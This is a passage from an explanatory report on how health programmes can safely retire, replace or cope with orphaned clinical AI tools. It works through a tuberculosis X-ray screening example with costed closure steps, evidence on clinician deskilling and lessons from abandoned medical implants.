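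The guidance is best practice, last reviewed in January 2023. The regulator calls the planning "essential" but "not legally required". For hospitals in England and Wales, the guidance refers to the clinical safety standard DCB0160. Under that standard, a hospital considers whether decommissioning needs its own clinical risk management process. It also plans for the replacement system and the transfer of data, and issues a safety report.

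DCB0160 has more legal force but is not fully binding either, since health bodies must only "have regard to" it, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Legal changes in 2025 and 2026 allow later versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups said the current standards did not deal properly with AI and should cover monitoring after deployment in more detail. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

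Even an organisation that wants to retire an old system may struggle to do so. *Managing legacy technology*, also from the British government, lists small budgets, a lack of skills, uncertainty about who owns the system, and suppliers' exit terms among the common obstacles, and an orphaned system may face all four.

### Tools that health systems dropped in 2025

Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* collects accounts from American hospital executives. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual navigator meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it pointed them to urgent or emergency care when they had better choices. City of Hope stopped using commercial AI for improving clinical documentation over security and privacy concerns, and built its own tool. FMOL Health, in Louisiana,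 ended a contract for billing software before it went live because installing it was far more complicated than the supplier had said. Mahaska Health, which has one hospital, gave up separate AI pilots that were unproven or that its main records supplier was likely to duplicate.

John Muir Health, in California, kept pilots that had disappointing results, low use and cost concerns because the suppliers were still improving the products. That reason does not apply to an orphaned system, which will not improve if the hospital waits.

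These are executives' own short accounts, and none describes how the hospital checked on patients whom a tool had already advised. Outside the magazine, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes an American health system that counts retired AI tools among the successes of its monitoring. If a hospital treats every withdrawal as a failure, its staff have a reason to hide problems.

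Organisations often abandon AI only after people have started using it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents, 77 of which (85%) had already been deployed. The database collects controversies, so it probably misses most quiet retirements and projects that ended before launch.

### When an unmonitored system may be better than none

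The MHRA tells hospitals to weigh the risk of keeping an old system against the risk of withdrawing it. The comparison is hardest when nobody is monitoring the system and the clinic has no specialist to take over its work. Suppose the tuberculosis programme's data officer left four months ago, nobody has tested the software's accuracy since, and the 25 clinics still have no radiologist.

The manager first has to work out what would replace the software. There is usually some alternative, because stopping the software frees the sputum tests that its flagged patients were using. If the clinics gave the same number of tests to patients chosen at random, they would test 21.4% of patients and find about 21.4% of the cases, so software with a lower sensitivity than that would find fewer cases than random testing.

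Nurses could do better than a lottery by asking about coughs, fever and weight loss. If their questions picked out 60% of people with tuberculosis and 20% of people without it, the laboratory would receive 416 samples a week, slightly fewer than the 428 it receives now. The programme would then find 1,200 cases a year.

| Software's present sensitivity | Cases found a year | Compared with nurses' questions |
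|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,800 | 600 more |
| 70% | 1,400 | 200 more |
| 50% | 1,000 | 200 fewer |
| 30% | 600 | 600 fewer |

The software is the better choice if its sensitivity is above 60%. The manager does not know which row is correct but can estimate how likely each is. With probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from top to bottom, the software would find 1,500 cases a year on average, 300 more than the nurses.

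Those probabilities are guesses, and a short test would be better. For two weeks, nurses could question everyone while the software reads every X-ray, and the laboratory could test anyone whom either picks out. This would take about 630 extra tests and cost $6,300. The nurses' questions should lead to about 48 confirmed cases. If the software flags at least 37 of those 48, its sensitivity is very probably above 60%, since software with a sensitivity of exactly 60% would do that well only about 1% of the time. But all 48 people would have symptoms, and their disease may be easier to see on an X-ray, so a result only just above 37 would be weak reassurance.

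This comparison suits a system whose mistakes leave patients roughly as well off as they would have been without it. If software misses a person's tuberculosis, they are in much the same position as if they had never had an X-ray, although the clear result may persuade them to ignore a cough. But a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can injure someone who would otherwise have been fine. A deployer that cannot monitor a system that can cause such injuries should normally stop it, even if nothing can replace it.

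Allowing unmonitored use also has a drawback that isn't in the table. If clinics seem to manage without monitoring, the ministry has less reason to pay for it, and a temporary exception can last for years. The manager should therefore put the decision in writing, set an end date no more than three months away, and tell the clinics that nobody has checked the software recently. Nurses should also look up each new tuberculosis patient in the X-ray log. If the programme cannot do even that, it will not find out when the software has become a worse choice than the nurses' questions, so it should switch to the questions.

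### "AI debris"

Some effects of an AI system persist after a clinic or other organisation stops using it. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title term for these effects, divides them into six kinds, and gives a question for identifying each. The table applies them to the tuberculosis programme.

| What may remain | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Do people doubt the institution, even if the system never affected them? | Patients refuse X-rays at every clinic |
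| Responsibility that nobody holds | Can the institution name who must put things right? | Complaints go to a project office that has closed |
| Lost skills | Could staff do the original task well today? | Newer nurses have never screened patients by their symptoms |
| Contaminated data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | The register lists people with tuberculosis as healthy |
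| Leftover procedures | Does the work still assume that the system's answers exist? | The laboratory rejects samples that arrive without a score |
| Harm without a remedy | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | A woman whom the software wrongly cleared is still untreated |

The paper relies mainly on argument, with two illustrative cases, neither from health care. In one, Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", and later dropped it. Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how the tool affected Amazon's hiring afterwards, so any lasting influence is an inference.

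The other case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and according to reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is good evidence that harm, distrust and unresolved questions about responsibility can outlast a system. It provides little evidence about skills, data or procedures, which matter most to a clinic that has to resume work by hand.

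Frimpong also proposes a withdrawal protocol that runs from defining the trigger to recording the lessons, but admits that an organisation that documents its own failure and names a responsible officer may be producing evidence for a lawsuit. Frimpong therefore thinks that buyers or regulators would have to require the protocol, with some legal protection for people who report honestly.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

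There is some measured evidence on skills, mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced such software. The study looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, this fell to 22.4% of 648 procedures.

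That is a relative fall of about a fifth, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall. Sánchez calls the result an early signal and notes that it does not show a lasting loss of skill.

A later trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

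| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better with AI than before it, but the gain did not last. Once the AI was gone, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone, but their trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the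 end than at the start, and five found them more often.

Both studies concern doctors who could already do the job without AI, so neither applies well to a clinic where the software came first and nobody ever learned to read X-rays. Such a clinic has no skill to recover, so it has to hire someone, send its images elsewhere or identify patients by another method. Where staff do know an older method, regular practice days without the software are an easy precaution.

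### The closure, step by step

Governments have published closure procedures for their own agencies. *Statement 40* and *Statement 41* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI list things that agencies "must" do, although the agency behind the standard says that agencies are only "encouraged" to apply it (DTA, 2025). Government Digital Service's *Retiring service components securely* covers British government IT in general. The steps below adapt this guidance, and some of Frimpong's advice, to the tuberculosis programme.

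1. Name the person who can order the stop, and a deputy. The order should give the date, the reason and the parts of the system that will close. Before anyone switches anything off, the data officer copies the logs, scores, settings and software version, because the later steps depend on them.

2. Warn users and patients. Clinics need the date, the reason and instructions for working without the system. The laboratory and any other service that receives the software's results need the same notice. Patients who are waiting for a result should hear who will give it to them. If the system is a chatbot, some users may have become attached to it, a factor in American guidance that *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) summarises.

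3. Restore the earlier way of working before the software stops. Nurses practise the symptom questions, clinics receive paper forms, and the laboratory agrees to accept samples without a score. Two clinics should switch first, so that the programme can correct the forms before the other 23 need them.

4. Review recent decisions. If the system is closing only because money has run out, and it passed its latest accuracy check, staff can concentrate on unfinished cases. If it may have been wrong, they need to go back to the last check that it passed. The software clears about 6,550 people a month, and a sputum test for all of them would cost $65,500. Among those 6,550, about 17 would have tuberculosis at a sensitivity of 90%, or about 83 at 50%. The programme could start with people who have HIV or had reported symptoms, ask a radiologist to read their stored X-rays, and tell everyone else to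 return if they develop a cough.

5. Export the data, then delete the copies that nobody needs. The ministry should be able to open the exported records without the old software, and should test this on another computer. The register should mark which results came from the AI, so that nobody later mistakes "cleared" for a doctor's finding. Ordinary deletion can leave recoverable data behind, so a company that wipes the servers should provide a certificate.

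6. Close the accounts. This includes passwords, cloud services, automatic payments and links to other systems. The ministry should keep control of the old web address for a few years, because a criminal who bought it could put up a false login page for clinics that still have the link.

7. Keep the records that an investigator or an injured patient might need. They include the logs, test results, incident reports and the order to stop. A closing report should list any remaining risks and who is responsible for each. The ministry should keep all this for at least as long as patients can bring claims.

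8. Check afterwards for harm. Greenberg reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to keep watching for effects that were not immediately apparent. For six months, nurses should keep looking up new tuberculosis patients in the saved log. The programme should also count confirmed cases. On the earlier assumptions, these would fall from 150 a month to about 100, and a fall to 60 would mean that the replacement was not working as planned.

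### Orphaned medical implants

People who depend on a product can be harmed when its maker abandons it, as some users of a retinal implant were. Second Sight's Argus II used 60 electrodes on the retina to restore limited black-and-white vision to people with an inherited form of blindness. More than 350 people received one, according to Fierce Biotech. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* reports that the company began to phase it out in 2019 after years of financial trouble and paused all technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again. Ross Doerr, one of the users, said in a recording broadcast by Science Friday that lifetime support lasts as long as the company that promises it.

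Specialists have since tried to define abandonment. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes how a group reviewed 734 articles on neurological devices, found only seven relevant to the topic, and then agreed on a definition. Under that definition, abandonment includes failing to cover the basics of patient consent, to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, or to deal with urgent safety needs.

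A labelled lifetime would be useful for AI as well. If a contract commits the developer to supporting an X-ray reader until December 2030, the ministry can plan its replacement, and everyone will know if the developer leaves early.

The comparison is misleading in other respects. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* explains that an unsupported implant has to be removed, with the risks of surgery, or stay inactive in the body. A clinic can uninstall software and may be able to buy another product. People with an implant also know they have one, and a user whose sight disappears notices at once, but a patient whose X-ray the software misread may never learn that software was involved. Patients of an orphaned AI system may need someone to turn it off rather than keep it working, which is what implant users usually need.

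### A closure without notice

Some systems stop before anyone can plan for it. European rules on advance notice are little help when a company fails suddenly. Babyl, for example, stopped operating in the same year that its parent company collapsed. The tuberculosis programme's servers could likewise stop working without warning, with nobody at the developer answering the phone.

| Day | What to do |
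|---|---|
| Monday | Clinics start the symptom questions without waiting for an explanation. The head of IT asks the hosting company whether the cause is a fault, an unpaid bill or a closure. |
| Tuesday | Each clinic lists the people who had an X-ray but no result, and those whom the software flagged but the laboratory has not tested. The flagged people get the first sputum tests. |
| Wednesday | Staff save whatever is still within reach, such as images on the X-ray machines, printed results and old monthly reports. The head of IT cuts the developer's connections to other health systems. |
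| Thursday | The ministry tells the regulator and neighbouring countries that use the software. It writes to the developer's administrator, if there is one, to ask for the patient data and for a halt to any deletion. |
| Friday | The programme manager chooses between continuing by hand, sending X-rays to a remote radiologist and testing another product, and sets a date to review the choice. |

If the problem is an unpaid bill and the contract lets the ministry take over the account, about $5,000 would pay for another month, giving the ministry time to begin shutting the system down in an orderly way.

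Software installed on the clinics' own computers may keep working after the company closes. If it does, the manager has time to run the two-week comparison with the nurses' questions, but should first disconnect the computers from the internet.

The programme cannot recreate a log that existed only on the developer's servers. Without it, nobody can tell which patients the software cleared in the past few months or whom to call back. Exporting the log to a ministry computer every Friday, as a spreadsheet of about 2,000 lines, would limit the loss to a week's results.
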